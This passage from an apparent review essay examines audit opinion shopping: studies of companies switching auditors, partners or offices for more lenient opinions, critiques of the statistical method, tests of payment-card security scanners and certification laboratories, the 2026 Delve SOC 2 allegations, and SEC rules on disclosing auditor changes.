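A company can also seek a more lenient auditor without leaving its audit firm. In *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2016) applied Lennox's method to changes of partner in China, which publishes the names of the partners who sign each audit. They found that companies obtained better opinions by influencing their audit firm's decision to change the partner. Companies were more likely to succeed when they provided more of the firm's income, and less likely when the firm was a partnership rather than a corporation. Partners in a partnership usually have more of their own money at risk, so both results are consistent with auditors weighing lost fees against what they would lose if exposed.

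They also compared the partners' records. When a company's opinion improved after a change of partner, the incoming partner was more inclined to give clean opinions than the outgoing one. This comparison provides evidence about the particular successor a company got, whereas Lennox's method predicts only what a successor in general would do. The companies that shopped successfully also had lower-quality earnings.

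*Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found the reverse of the Chinese pattern in Spain. Companies obtained better opinions by changing audit firms, but there was no evidence that they did so by changing partners. Even so, companies seemed to prefer to seek a new partner, which makes sense if a new partner costs less than a new firm. What works in one country's audit market may not work in another's.

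American evidence on changes of office within one audit firm is more favourable to the companies. Chen and colleagues studied such moves between 2000 and 2017 and found that companies did avoid going-concern opinions by switching offices. The companies that succeeded were more often at low risk of bankruptcy. They tended to choose offices that seldom gave warnings to companies that then survived, and their later earnings were of higher quality than those of companies whose moves had failed. One would expect the opposite if they had been hiding trouble. A sound company that had received an undeserved warning should want an office with few false alarms, though an office that rarely warned anyone would also have few.

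A company can want more from an auditor than a favorable opinion. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* examines changes in accounting estimates. A company that spreads the cost of a $10 million machine over five years charges $2 million a year against profit. If it decides the machine will last ten years, it charges $1 million a year, and annual profit rises by $1 million even though the machine is the same. An auditor has to judge whether the new estimate is reasonable.

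After changing auditors, companies raised profit through discretionary changes of estimate more often and by larger amounts. The companies that did this were later more likely to restate their profits downwards, and their shares did worse in the following years. They tended to have switched in the fourth quarter or after a disagreement with the old auditor, and they received fewer going-concern opinions. This is strong evidence that these companies were looking for leniency, because it includes what they did under their new auditors and does not depend only on an estimate of what the old auditors would have written.

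### The dispute over going-concern opinions after 2002

Researchers disagree about whether companies still shopped for going-concern opinions after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the regulation of auditors.

Newton and colleagues mainly studied opinions on financial controls, but they also tested for going-concern shopping. They found none between 2005 and 2011, though they did find some before 2002. They suggest that companies had come to have more reason to influence the new opinions on controls, because investors can often predict a going-concern warning from a company's losses and missed debt payments. The cost of lawsuits after a false clean opinion may also have made auditors more careful.

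A simpler explanation is that their sample included too few going-concern opinions to reliably show an effect. It covered only companies that had a Big Four auditor the year before, which were larger and safer than average, and fewer than 1% received going-concern opinions. Only 91 of the 11,361 company-years came right after a year with such an opinion. Companies changed auditors in 2.8% of the sample, and at that rate there would have been two or three changes among the 91. Even if a going-concern opinion had tripled the rate, there would have been about eight.

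Desai, Kidwell and colleagues (2024), in *Do publicly traded companies engage in opinion shopping*, criticised the restriction to Big Four clients. Their very different sample covered 3,795 company-years of distressed American companies between 2004 and 2015, with auditors of every size. Going-concern opinions made up 32% of the opinions, and 8.3% of companies changed auditors. They found opinion shopping, more clearly among companies that ended up with auditors outside the Big Four.

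The result for companies with Big Four auditors is hard to use. The published table marks the coefficient as significant at the 5% level but gives a *z*-statistic of −0.22, which would make it indistinguishable from zero, so the significance marking, the statistic, or both must be wrong.

The findings also depend on which years are studied. In *The Impact of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on Clients' Audit Opinion Shopping Behavior*, Choi, Chung and colleagues (2016) compared 2001 with 2004 and 2005. They found opinion shopping in their sample, but less of it after the Act, and concluded that the stricter regime had at least partly restrained companies. Chung and colleagues, who studied more years, found the same sharp fall between 2004 and 2006, but shopping then returned to its earlier level.

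Auditors were certainly readier to give warnings in those years. Desai and colleagues cite research by Geiger and others, which found that 40% of companies that went bankrupt before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 had received a going-concern opinion, compared with 70% of those that went bankrupt afterwards. A scandal of that size may frighten auditors for a few years whatever the law says. If so, it is not surprising that opinion shopping returned once the fear had worn off.

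Going-concern shopping seems more likely to have continued after 2002 than to have stopped. The companies with most reason to shop were in poor financial health and often used smaller audit firms, and Newton and colleagues had few such companies in their data. But nearly all the studies that found shopping depend on Lennox's method, so together they are weaker evidence than they would be if their methods differed.

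### Problems with the method

Desai and colleagues' results show one of the problems unusually clearly. Their main shopping measure is the difference between a company's score with a successor and its score with the incumbent. That difference is 0.579, less 0.495 if the company had a going-concern opinion last year, plus or minus amounts that depend on its size, profitability, bankruptcy risk and type of auditor. But the equation that predicts changes of auditor already includes those last four variables as separate terms, so the only new information the shopping measure can add is last year's opinion.

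The two are therefore the same test. In the equation for changes of auditor, the shopping measure has a coefficient of −1.171. Multiplying this by −0.495 gives 0.580, the coefficient that Desai and colleagues report when they replace the measure with last year's opinion. The *z*-statistic is 8.45 in both versions, apart from its sign, and both fit the data equally well. The second version therefore adds no evidence to the first, although Desai and colleagues treat it as further support. Both show that distressed companies changed auditors more often after a going-concern opinion. These companies may have been shopping for a better opinion, or they may have wanted a cheaper auditor because they were running out of money.

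The match is exact only when the measure uses scores, though Desai and colleagues report similar results with probabilities. Other studies include more facts about each company, but last year's opinion still strongly affects their measures. In the 2014 working paper by Choi and colleagues, 83% of the companies that switched after a going-concern opinion counted as shoppers, against 28% of those that switched after a clean one. Their measure also depends on how long the auditor has served. Their definition doesn't specify whether a company that has just switched counts as having an auditor with almost no tenure. If it does, the short tenure alone will lower the company's measure.

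The opinions that their companies actually received are less dramatic than the statistical results:

| Choi and colleagues, 2004–2012 | Had a going-concern opinion last year | Of these, clean this year | Had a clean opinion last year | Of these, going-concern this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the auditor | 2,640 | 16% | 25,169 | 5% |
| Switched, classed as shopping | 462 | 18% | 542 | 18% |
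| Switched, other | 92 | 17% | 1,428 | 9% |

Among companies that started with a going-concern opinion, shoppers moved to a clean one about as often as other companies that switched auditors, and only slightly more often than companies that kept theirs. Choi and colleagues point out that 8.3% of all the shoppers made this move, against 1.1% of the other switchers. But 46% of the shoppers had started with a going-concern opinion, compared with only 6% of the other switchers.

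Lennox's objection applies to this table too. The shoppers may have been in worse condition than the companies that stayed, so an equal rate of escape would be a success. The high share of shoppers that went from a clean opinion to a warning suggests that many of them were in decline. The evidence for a gain from switching then comes almost entirely from the equation's adjustment for their condition, and the raw figures do little to confirm it.

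That adjustment accounts only for differences the researcher can observe. *P*1 for a company that stayed is estimated from the opinions given to companies that switched, and the two groups may differ in ways that do not appear in the accounts. For example, a company about to sign a large contract may change to a bigger audit firm to prepare for growth, then receive a clean opinion because of the contract. The equation would attribute that opinion to the change of auditor. Hidden trouble at a company that switches would bias the estimate the other way. Matching each company with a similar one, as Choi and colleagues did, has the same limit, and they acknowledge that measurement errors may have affected their findings.

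The method also cannot detect threats. If an auditor softens its opinion because the client has talked about leaving, the company stays and gets a clean opinion. Where this happens often, it lowers the estimate of *P*0 and makes incumbents appear naturally lenient. The studies may therefore overstate shopping by companies that changed auditors for innocent reasons and still miss much of the pressure on auditors who kept their clients.

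To study this, researchers also need thousands of published opinions, with the auditor's name and the date of each change. Confidential attestations leave no such record. If a company never published the first assessor's conclusion, researchers could not make even a crude before-and-after comparison.

The opinions alone cannot show whether a company was looking for a different view or a weaker auditor, because *P*1 is below *P*0 in both cases. The evidence comes from what happened later. The false clean opinions before bankruptcies, the downward restatements and the generous new estimates all suggest that many companies that changed auditors to shop for an opinion were hiding something. The moves between offices of the same firm suggest that some companies were escaping an auditor's mistake.

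It is harder to say how often the auditors knowingly gave way, because a lenient auditor who honestly believes in a failing company will also wrongly give it a clean opinion and accept a generous estimate of how long a machine will last. The finding of higher fees is the only one here that bears directly on the auditors' motives, and it is among the weakest.

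## Are opinions on internal controls and security shopped for too?

A security assessor judges whether a company's defences work, not whether its accounts are right, so the nearest equivalent in financial auditing is the opinion on financial controls. Newton and colleagues looked for evidence that companies shop for these opinions, using 11,846 company-years of US data from 2005 to 2011.

### How an auditor grades a flaw in controls

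Suppose an auditor finds that one employee can both add a supplier to the company's books and approve payments to it. As far as the auditor can tell, nobody has stolen anything and the accounts are correct. The auditor must still grade the flaw by how likely it is to let a misstatement through and how large that misstatement could be. A material weakness means an adverse opinion on the company's controls. A less severe flaw may count as a significant deficiency, which the auditor reports to management and the audit committee, but the published opinion stays clean.

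The rules give little help in distinguishing a material weakness from a significant deficiency. A flaw is a material weakness if it leaves a "reasonable possibility", meaning more than a remote one, of a material misstatement. For materiality, the PCAOB points to a Supreme Court test of whether a reasonable investor would probably have thought that the fact "significantly altered" the total mix of information. Researchers cited by Newton and colleagues observe that the test for a material weakness therefore depends on the word "significantly", even though a "significant" deficiency is the less serious category.

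A material misstatement in the current accounts would be objective evidence of a material weakness. Without such a misstatement, two honest auditors can easily disagree about whether a material weakness exists. One may expect the monthly check of bank statements to catch a false payment, while the other has seen that check fail at another company. If the company fixes the flaw before year-end, the auditor must also judge whether the fix is good enough.

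A company can use this uncertainty to persuade its auditor to classify a problem as a significant deficiency instead of a material weakness, or look for an auditor who would do so without persuasion. Investors see a clean opinion in either case, and they have few other ways to learn about weak controls.

American regulators suspected that auditors were judging internal controls too leniently. The number of reported material weaknesses fell from 629 in the first year after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to 141 in 2011. Some of the fall probably reflects better controls, but PCAOB inspectors found that in 15% of the audits they examined over three years, the audit firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on controls. Careless auditing could explain that finding even if no company shopped for opinions. Newton and colleagues found shopping about equally strong before and after 2008, so they do not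 think an increase in shopping explains the fall.

### Which companies dismissed their auditors

Auditors gave adverse opinions on controls in 4.2% of the company-years, and companies dismissed their auditors in 2.8%. Using Lennox's method, Newton and colleagues estimated that a successor would be on average 2.5 percentage points more likely than the incumbent to give an adverse opinion, so most companies could expect a better result by keeping their auditor.

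Companies were more likely to dismiss their auditor when the successor was predicted to be more lenient. The effect is statistically clear but modest. The published coefficient implies that if the successor's chance of giving an adverse opinion fell by ten percentage points relative to the incumbent's, a 2.8% chance of dismissal would rise to about 3.5%. Ten points is a large difference, since the middle half of the sample spans only about four.

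Wilkins, one of the four researchers, said in an American Accounting Association press release that companies shop for these opinions "to a significant degree". The study by Newton and colleagues gives good reason to think that some companies do, but it doesn't establish how many, or estimate how many adverse opinions they avoided this way.

As in the going-concern studies, the shopping measure depends partly on last year's opinion. Companies that received an adverse opinion on controls last year dismiss their auditors more often, and the equation for dismissals does not account for that opinion separately. Some of what looks like shopping may therefore be companies reacting to the adverse opinion. Newton and colleagues cite Ettredge and others (2011), who found that companies with adverse opinions on controls tended to replace their auditors with better ones, apparently to improve their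 reporting or to show that they had improved it.

The timing of dismissals helps separate the two explanations. A company that wants a fresh start after last year's adverse opinion can dismiss its auditor at once, while one trying to avoid an adverse opinion this year has to wait until it can predict one. Auditors usually notice badly designed controls in the second quarter, test whether controls work in the third and fourth, and settle the opinion near or after the end of the year.

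Of the 322 dismissals, 237 came in the first half of the financial year and 85 in the second. Predicted leniency was much more strongly linked to late dismissals than to early ones. For a company with an average chance of a late dismissal, about 0.8%, a ten-point advantage from switching would raise that chance to 1.4%. The same advantage would raise the chance of an early dismissal only from about 2.1% to 2.3%, an increase that was not statistically significant. Companies also moved to a smaller auditor, outside the Big Four, after about 54% of late dismissals, compared with 33% of early ones.

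Shopping explains this pattern better than a fresh start does, though there were only 85 dismissals. There is no obvious reason why late fee disputes, which can also end in dismissal, would happen mainly at companies whose next auditor would be more lenient about controls.

### Competition among auditors

Newton and colleagues also compared cities with close competition among auditors to cities without it, using three measures of competition. The first was the gap in market share between the company's auditor and the nearest rival office in the same metropolitan area. The second was the same gap within the company's industry. The third was the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares of all auditors in the area, which is lower when many firms of similar size share the market.

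All three measures gave similar results. On the first, a ten-point advantage from switching would raise a 2.8% chance of dismissal to about 4.1% in the more competitive half of markets, and would make almost no difference in the other half. When Newton and colleagues used scores instead of probabilities, they also found some shopping in the less competitive markets, but the effect was about half as strong.

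They suggest that auditors in competitive markets have less bargaining power and are more likely to give way on how severe a flaw is. But a company with more auditors nearby also has a better chance of finding one who honestly grades flaws more leniently, which is how competition does harm in Skreta and Veldkamp's model of credit ratings. The data cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

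The evidence is mixed on whether audits are better or worse where there is little competition. *The existence and effect of competition in the audit market* cites several studies that link concentrated markets with higher fees and lower quality, and others that find the opposite. Competition could make the typical auditor work harder and still make it easier for a company with bad controls to find one who doesn't.

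### What the Big Four sample leaves out

The companies that dismissed their auditors had all started with a Big Four firm. Of these, 197 moved to another Big Four firm, 90 to a middle-sized firm and 35 to a smaller one. When Newton and colleagues kept only the moves between Big Four firms, the evidence of shopping was weaker. It disappeared when they measured the gain from switching in probabilities but remained when they used scores.

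Much of the effect may therefore come from companies that moved to smaller auditors. Those auditors could have been more willing to please or worse at finding flaws, and the study's data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The sample also excludes companies that moved from a small auditor to a large one, which are the most likely to fit the fresh-start explanation.

Adding 1,806 observations of companies with smaller auditors hardly changed the overall result. But Newton and colleagues report only the combined estimate, so it is unclear whether these companies shopped more or less than the rest. This matters for security, where an assessor may be a small specialist firm with few other clients to lose.

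Newton and colleagues also tested 1,124 company-years in which the accounts turned out to be misstated but the auditor had reported no material weakness. Dismissals and retentions followed predicted leniency in this group as well. They suggest that shopping may partly explain the missing warnings. The test is useful because many of these clean opinions were probably false, but it doesn't show that another auditor would have warned about the same companies.

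### Payment-card scanners

Researchers seldom know what the right opinion would have been in a financial audit, but security researchers can build a system with known flaws and see which assessors pass it. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020), Rahaman, Wang and Yao did this with the services that check online shops for the payment-card industry.

Shops that take card payments must meet a security standard set by a council of the major card brands. To keep its account, a shop regularly sends its bank evidence that it complies, including the result of a quarterly scan by an outside company. The shop chooses and pays this company, which scans the shop's website remotely and automatically. A shop may also need a visit from a human assessor, but only if it handles more than about a million transactions a year.

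Rahaman and colleagues built a working online shop with 35 security flaws. A remote scan could in principle detect 29 of them, and the rules required a shop to fix 26 of those to pass. They then bought or tried six scanning services, four from the council's approved list and two from outside it. After each service's first scan, they fixed only the flaws it required them to fix and ordered another scan, repeating this until the shop received its certificate.

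| Scanner | Price per year | On the approved list | Flaws detected (of 29) | Flaws removed before certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,190 | Yes | 21 | 21 |
| 5 | $250 | Yes | 16 | 13 |
| 1 | $2,995 | Yes | 17 | 10 |
| 4 | $495 | Yes | 17 | 10 |
| 6 | $236 | No | 16 | 9 |
| 3 | $804 | No | 7 | 3 |

(Scanners 1 and 4 use the same scanning system. The last column includes flaws that disappeared as a side effect of another repair.)

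All six scanners certified a shop that still had serious flaws. None flagged, for example, that customers' login details travelled over an unencrypted connection. The scanners sent tens of thousands of requests to the site and apparently looked for many of the flaws they missed. Such failures are better evidence of weak tools than of leniency.

Other failures do show leniency. Every scanner found that the shop's database was reachable from the open internet. The council's guidelines made this an automatic failure, but only scanners 2 and 5 failed the shop for it. The other four listed it as a minor matter and let the shop pass. Scanner 5, however, found that the site revealed details of its server software and did not insist on a repair, although the rules required one. An auditor is lenient in much the same way when it grades a material weakness as a significant deficiency.

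Any leniency in these scans was built into the service, not granted to a particular client. The scans ran without human involvement, and the companies had no reason to favour a newly registered, unknown shop. A shop that wanted an easy pass would only have had to find a lenient scanner.

Finding a lenient scanner would also have been cheap. Rahaman and colleagues spent $1,198 in all, and two of the scanners had free trials. A shop could try several in private and submit the result it liked best. Price would have been a poor guide, since the $250 scanner required more repairs than the $2,995 one. Published tests might have been a better guide for both honest customers and opinion shoppers, but some scanning companies forbid their customers to publish results, so Rahaman and colleagues withheld the scanners' names.

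A shop could have an honest reason for leaving the strictest scanner. Scanner 2 misread how the researchers' site handled prices in several currencies and wrongly reported that an attacker could insert commands into the site's database. The researchers had to change harmless code to get their certificate.

Rahaman and colleagues also tested 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. This figure is weaker evidence about the scanners because they assumed that most sites had passed a scan, as banks require, but did not see the certificates. The banks may not have checked, or a flaw may have appeared after the scan. The most common disqualifying flaw, found on 63% of sites, was a failure to verify programs loaded from elsewhere, and only one of the six scanners had detected that flaw on the test site.

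Rahaman and colleagues argue that a lenient scanner could earn more than a strict one because customers who fail may leave, but they did not test whether customers do. The council told them that it warns or delists scanners after feedback from the scanners' customers. That feedback may help identify a scanner that raises false alarms, but a customer that passed too easily has little reason to complain.

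### Laboratories that the vendor chooses

Makers of security products also choose and pay the laboratories that test them. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) traces the history of this arrangement. A 1970 report for the US Department of Defense recommended that experts acting for the user of a system should test it, and for some years the National Security Agency tested products itself. Two later schemes, FIPS-140 and Common Criteria, handed the testing to commercial laboratories. A vendor will naturally prefer a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner.

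Both schemes guard against this by having a government body read the laboratory's report and decide whether to issue the certificate. That body can also withdraw the licence of a laboratory that does poor work. However, Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence, and they report that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business because of those standards.

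That complaint is the most direct sign in this literature that vendors move to more lenient assessors, but it is not strong evidence. A laboratory that loses customers would rather blame its high standards than its prices, and Murdoch and colleagues give no names or numbers.

*Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) gives better evidence that the testing was poor. It describes attacks on two certified and widely used terminals for entering card PINs, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. Under the security requirements, such terminals had to resist devices that record the customer's PIN. On the i3300, an attacker needed only to cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a wire that carried the PIN unencrypted. A compartment at the back of the terminal had room for the recording device.

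When the researchers asked which laboratory had approved the i3300, nobody would tell them, and they could not get the report. Under Common Criteria, the laboratory's name and the report should both have been public. A licensed laboratory had examined the terminal, but no government body had reviewed the laboratory's work. The British banks' trade association ran its own version of the scheme without this step. It called the terminals "evaluated" rather than "certified", but vendors did not always make this distinction.

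So the laboratory had no public readers and no government reviewer, and the threat to its licence meant little while its name was secret. This is the closest case here to a confidential attestation that went wrong. It doesn't show that the vendor chose the laboratory for its leniency, since a laboratory can also overlook a wire through incompetence.

A vendor can also get a good certificate from a strict laboratory by limiting what the laboratory examines. IBM's 4758, a device that protects banks' secret keys, earned the highest FIPS-140 rating for its hardware and core software. The examination did not cover the IBM program that decided which keys a user could take out of the device. Bond found that a user could make the device generate two short keys, work out each by trying every possibility, and join them into a long key that the device trusted. The user could then export the bank's other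 keys encrypted under the long key and decrypt them. The search for the short keys took two days in 2001.

The certificate was accurate about the parts it covered, so the vendor did not need a lenient laboratory. A vendor can negotiate a narrow scope instead of shopping for an opinion, and a reader who sees only the rating will not notice that the scope is narrow.

Murdoch and colleagues describe how bank customers can lose money when certificates mislead. Banks have cited the certification of their systems in disputes with customers over missing money, often without disclosing the reports, which leaves the customers unable to check what the certificate covered. The chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance* explains that evaluation is needed and difficult because one party often pays for protection while another bears the risk that it fails.

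### The allegations against Delve

Many technology companies need a SOC 2 report to sell to large customers. For this report, an accounting firm examines the company's controls over security and related matters and gives an opinion on them. Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for these examinations.

In March 2026 an anonymous writer who works for one of Delve's clients accused the company of fraud. DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026) alleges that the company gave clients invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. It also alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and that the auditors simply signed them. Blasting News' *Delve sotto accusa per 'fake compliance'* (2026), an Italian report, repeats an allegation that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical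 apart from the client's name, logo and signature.

Delve calls the accusations misleading and inaccurate. Blasting News' *Scandalo Delve* (2026) reports Delve's response that it only collects information for auditors, and that independent, licensed auditors write the final reports and opinions. Delve also said that it gives clients templates, not ready-made evidence, and that clients can choose their own auditor. DeepDelver replied that this left several of the main accusations unanswered.

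The similar wording alone proves little, because audit reports use a lot of standard text and the leaked documents were apparently drafts. Identical findings about hundreds of different companies would be much harder to explain.

If the allegations are true, most of what they describe is fabrication rather than opinion shopping. A company shopping for an opinion chooses among auditors who each examine something and reach a view. When someone invents the evidence or writes the conclusion in advance, there is no examination, and the opinion would be worthless even if the company's security were good.

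Opinion shopping and fraud overlap when a client knows that the auditor does no real examination, or prefers not to ask. An auditor that signs every report it receives is as lenient as possible, since it catches no flaws. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies, 400 of them flawed, all would pass with such an auditor, and 40% of the clean opinions would be false. A client that chose the auditor for this reason would be shopping for an opinion, while one that believed the examination was real would be a victim of fraud.

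DeepDelver's account of being a client falls between the two. Delve's sales staff promised that the work would take about ten hours instead of hundreds. They first asked for $15,000, but when the client mentioned a competitor, they lowered the price to $6,000, including a second certification and a penetration test. Once the work began, the client adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them. When the client said it was worried about failing the audit, Delve allegedly replied that no client had ever failed one.

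That answer should have alarmed a buyer who wanted to learn about its own security, but it reassured a buyer who needed a certificate to close a sale. DeepDelver says the company "just wanted to get the job done quickly and move on" and was impressed that well-known firms used Delve. By this account, the client wanted speed and a low price and did not set out to find a dishonest auditor. But a thorough examination takes time and money, so a buyer who chooses only on speed and price will tend to get a lenient assessor.

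This attitude is older than Delve. Government networks with sensitive information had to use products evaluated under Common Criteria, and in a GCN (2007) report on the scheme, Symantec's director of product certification said, "We're just going through the motions." Customers who rely on a certificate could demand more, but Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, warns that they may accept reports without studying their scope and put speed before rigour. It adds that nobody can tell how common the alleged practices are, but that they are probably not the norm.

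The allegations also suggest that auditors can face pressure from an intermediary that sends them clients, which the audit literature seldom considers. DeepDelver claims that more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months used one of two audit firms. If Delve did steer its clients to those firms, each firm would in effect have depended on a single customer, Delve, despite having hundreds of clients. DeAngelo argues that an auditor with many clients can risk losing one, but that protection fails if one intermediary can take them all away.

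### Evidence of leniency and evidence of movement

The scanner tests are the best evidence that some security assessors are lenient, because the researchers knew about the flaws in advance and five of the six scanners detected a disqualifying flaw in a shop but passed it anyway. Laboratories also approved PIN terminals with serious weaknesses, though perhaps because of poor work rather than leniency. If the allegations in the Delve case are true, they show something worse than leniency.

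This security evidence doesn't establish that companies move to lenient assessors. The laboratories' complaints about lost business suggest that they do, and DeepDelver describes a client that chose based on speed and price, but neither source tracks companies that went to a second assessor after failing an assessment. The evidence for such moves still comes mainly from financial controls, where Newton and colleagues observed the dismissals but had to estimate how lenient the next auditor would be.

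Payment cards might be a good place to look for both. Banks receive scan results from shops every quarter and could see which shops changed scanners. They might not see the failed scans from before a change, since a shop can withhold those, but the scanning companies would have them.

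## Does disclosing a change of auditor deter shopping?

A listed American company that changes its auditor must tell the public within days, whereas an online shop that changes its payment-card scanner tells nobody, except perhaps its bank. The SEC expanded the duty to disclose in 1988. Its chairman at the time, David Ruder, wanted more transparency "in potential opinion shopping situations", as quoted by Newton and colleagues. Disclosure could deter shopping in two ways. Investors may value a company less if its notice looks suspicious, and an auditor has less reason to fear a threat of dismissal if it knows that the dismissal would attract attention.

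### From the dismissal to the former auditor's letter

Suppose a listed company dismisses its auditor on a Monday, after an argument over whether a large sale belongs in this year's accounts or next year's. By Friday, four business days later, it must file a notice under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the form American companies use to report important events. Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a law firm's checklist, notes that the company cannot wait and report the change in its annual report, even if that report is due within days. When the SEC revised the form in 2004, it let companies file some items late without losing access to a quicker way of registering new securities for sale, but Item 4.01 was not one of them.

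Item 304 of the SEC's Regulation S-K sets out what the notice must contain. The SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017) explains that the company must state whether it dismissed the auditor or the auditor resigned or declined to stand for reappointment. The company must also give the date and state whether the board or one of its committees recommended or approved the decision. It must report any adverse, qualified or going-concern opinion, or any disclaimer of opinion, from the last two years.

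In practice that last item will mostly reveal going-concern opinions, because the SEC normally treats accounts with an adverse opinion, a qualified opinion or a disclaimer as a deficient filing. A dispute about accounting therefore tends to end before any auditor publishes an opinion on it, either because the company and the auditor agree or because the company dismisses the auditor. Outsiders will learn of the dispute only if the company reports it as a disagreement.

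The company must describe any disagreement, settled or not, from the last two financial years or the months since, if the auditor would have mentioned the matter in its report had it not been settled. Under Item 304, as reproduced by the online law library Chan Robles, a difference of opinion is enough, even if the two never argued and the auditor never put its view in writing. A first impression based on incomplete facts does not count if the auditor changed its mind after learning more.

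The company must also disclose "reportable events", which are problems the auditor raised, whether or not the company disputed them. These include material weaknesses in the company's controls, but may not include lesser deficiencies. A reportable event also occurs when the auditor tells the company about information that could undermine past or future accounts if investigated further, but leaves before it can investigate. A company therefore can't avoid disclosure by dismissing its auditor before the investigation is finished.

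A further item requires the company to name its new auditor and disclose whether, over the same period, it consulted that firm before switching about how to account for a particular transaction or what opinion the firm might give. The company must disclose the consultation if the firm gave a written report, or gave oral advice that the firm believed was an important factor in the company's decision. If the consultation concerned something the former auditor had disputed, the company must disclose it even if neither condition is met. The company must also summarise the new auditor's view and, if it consulted the former auditor on the same issue, that auditor's view. In the example, investors would learn that the old auditor wanted the sale in next year's accounts and that the new one had accepted it in this year's.

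The company must give its former auditor a copy of these disclosures no later than the day it files them. It must also ask the auditor for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees with them and, if not, where it disagrees. If the letter is not ready, the company must ask for it in time to file it within ten business days after filing the disclosures. The auditor may refuse, but the company must then report the refusal.

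One disclosure duty continues after the change of auditor. If the company has a similar and material transaction in the year of the change or the year after, and accounts for it in a way the former auditor would apparently have rejected, it must disclose the old dispute again and state how the former auditor's method would have changed the accounts. Lennox had to estimate what the former auditor would have decided, whereas this rule requires the company to publish something close to that decision. The rule covers only accounting methods, and it applies only if the company admits that there was a disagreement.

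### Does anyone have to give a reason?

The SEC's list of required items does not include the company's reason for the change. A 2008 SEC staff answer mentions a letter about the company's statements "concerning the reasons for the change", but the natural reading is that the letter covers whatever reasons the company chose to give. The one clear exception is that the company should disclose it if the PCAOB has revoked the auditor's registration.

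Most companies give no reason for changing auditor when the choice is theirs; in Lennox's American sample, only about one in five gave one. Investors can learn very little from a routine notice, even if it is correct. In a September 2008 notice, reproduced in part by PLI, a legal training organisation, a company reported that its audit committee had engaged PricewaterhouseCoopers with immediate effect and that the company had not consulted the firm beforehand on any of the listed matters. PLI calls the change very straightforward, and it probably was, but the wording would have been much the same if the company had switched merely because it guessed that its old auditor was about to become difficult.

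In Britain, section 519 of the Companies Act 2006 requires an auditor who leaves a public interest company, such as a listed company, bank or insurer, to send the company a statement of its reasons. Auditors of other companies can sometimes leave without providing one, for instance when their reasons are on a list of exempt reasons and they know of nothing that shareholders or creditors should be told. The company must normally send the statement to its shareholders, unless it persuades a court that the auditor is seeking needless publicity for defamatory material.

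The British approach has the advantage that the departing auditor, who writes the statement, has less to hide than the company. But a dismissed auditor knows only the reasons the company gave it. If the finance director said that the board wanted "a fresh pair of eyes", the auditor can report little else. It may also not want to look quarrelsome to prospective clients. The American letter has a narrower purpose, but it gives the auditor a specific claim to respond to. Cooley notes that if there were no disagreements, the company must say so explicitly. The former auditor then has to agree, contradict the company or refuse to answer. Reportable events are less well covered because a company that had none need not mention them, so an auditor who knows of one may have only an omission to point out rather than a false statement to correct.

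### What the auditors must ask each other

Two PCAOB standards add private checks to the public notice. Under AS 2610, a successor auditor must question its predecessor before finally accepting the audit. It asks about the managers' honesty, disagreements over accounting or audit procedures, what the predecessor told the audit committee about fraud and weak controls, and why the predecessor thinks the company changed auditors. The predecessor owes its client confidentiality, so it needs the company's permission to answer. If the company refuses, the successor must ask why and take the refusal into account, but it may still accept the audit.

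This conversation gives some support to Lu's model, in which the successor more closely examines a client that has just left another firm. It protects less well against a successor that badly wants the client, because that firm hears about the dispute but decides for itself how much the dispute matters.

The other standard, AS 6105, covers second opinions. When a company asks another accountant how to treat a particular transaction, or what opinion it might receive, the accountant must first consult the company's existing auditor to get all the relevant facts. The accountant also may not write a report on a hypothetical transaction. The standard addresses a concern of the Treadway Commission, which studied fraudulent financial reporting in the 1980s and feared that consulting a second firm would bring "commercial pressures" into what should be a technical question.

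The second-opinion rule can catch attempts at opinion shopping that the public notice misses. A company must disclose that it consulted the firm it hired, but not that it consulted firms that turned it down. Broadview, which tried several large accounting firms in search of one that would accept its treatment, would not have to disclose the refusals even today. Its existing auditor, however, should hear from each firm that gave formal advice on the question. That auditor can then tell the successor what it knows, if the company allows them to talk, but none of these exchanges are public.

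### What escapes disclosure

Requiring companies to disclose a change of auditor does not affect a company that keeps a lenient one, and the requirement usually does not cover a change of partner or office. Cooley warns that a move to an affiliate of the same audit firm counts as a change if the affiliate is a separate legal entity, which implies that a move between two offices of one entity does not. Item 4.01 would therefore not require companies to announce most of the office switches that Chen and colleagues studied.

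A company can also avoid having a disagreement to disclose by dismissing its auditor before the auditor raises the matter. For example, it might dismiss the auditor in April because it expects a going-concern warning the following February. But it would have to guess that early what the auditor will decide. Companies whose dismissals looked like shopping tended to wait until late in the year, when the auditor is most likely to have raised something that the company must disclose. Those companies evidently did not fear disclosure enough to act sooner, though any companies that kept their auditors because they feared it would not appear among the dismissals.

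Disclosure does protect auditors if it makes companies more hesitant to dismiss them. In the earlier calculation, an auditor gained by yielding if the chance of exposure was below 8%. If the prospect of a public notice meant that honesty raised the chance of dismissal by 30 percentage points instead of 50, that threshold would fall to 4.8%. This protection may be the main benefit of disclosure, but studies of dismissals would largely miss it, because it would show up as warnings that auditors felt able to give to clients that kept them.

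### The evidence that disclosure works

Investors do seem to react. Lennox cites a 1982 study by Smith and Nichols, which found that share prices fell when a company's notice of a change revealed a disagreement with its auditor. Managers who own shares or options then lose money by switching. Some of the fall may reflect the company's underlying trouble rather than the disagreement, but this makes little difference to a manager deciding whether to make a switch that would trigger the notice. *How to Read an 8-K*, an American guide for investors, still teaches the same reaction and opens with the example of a company whose auditor news "could raise a red flag".

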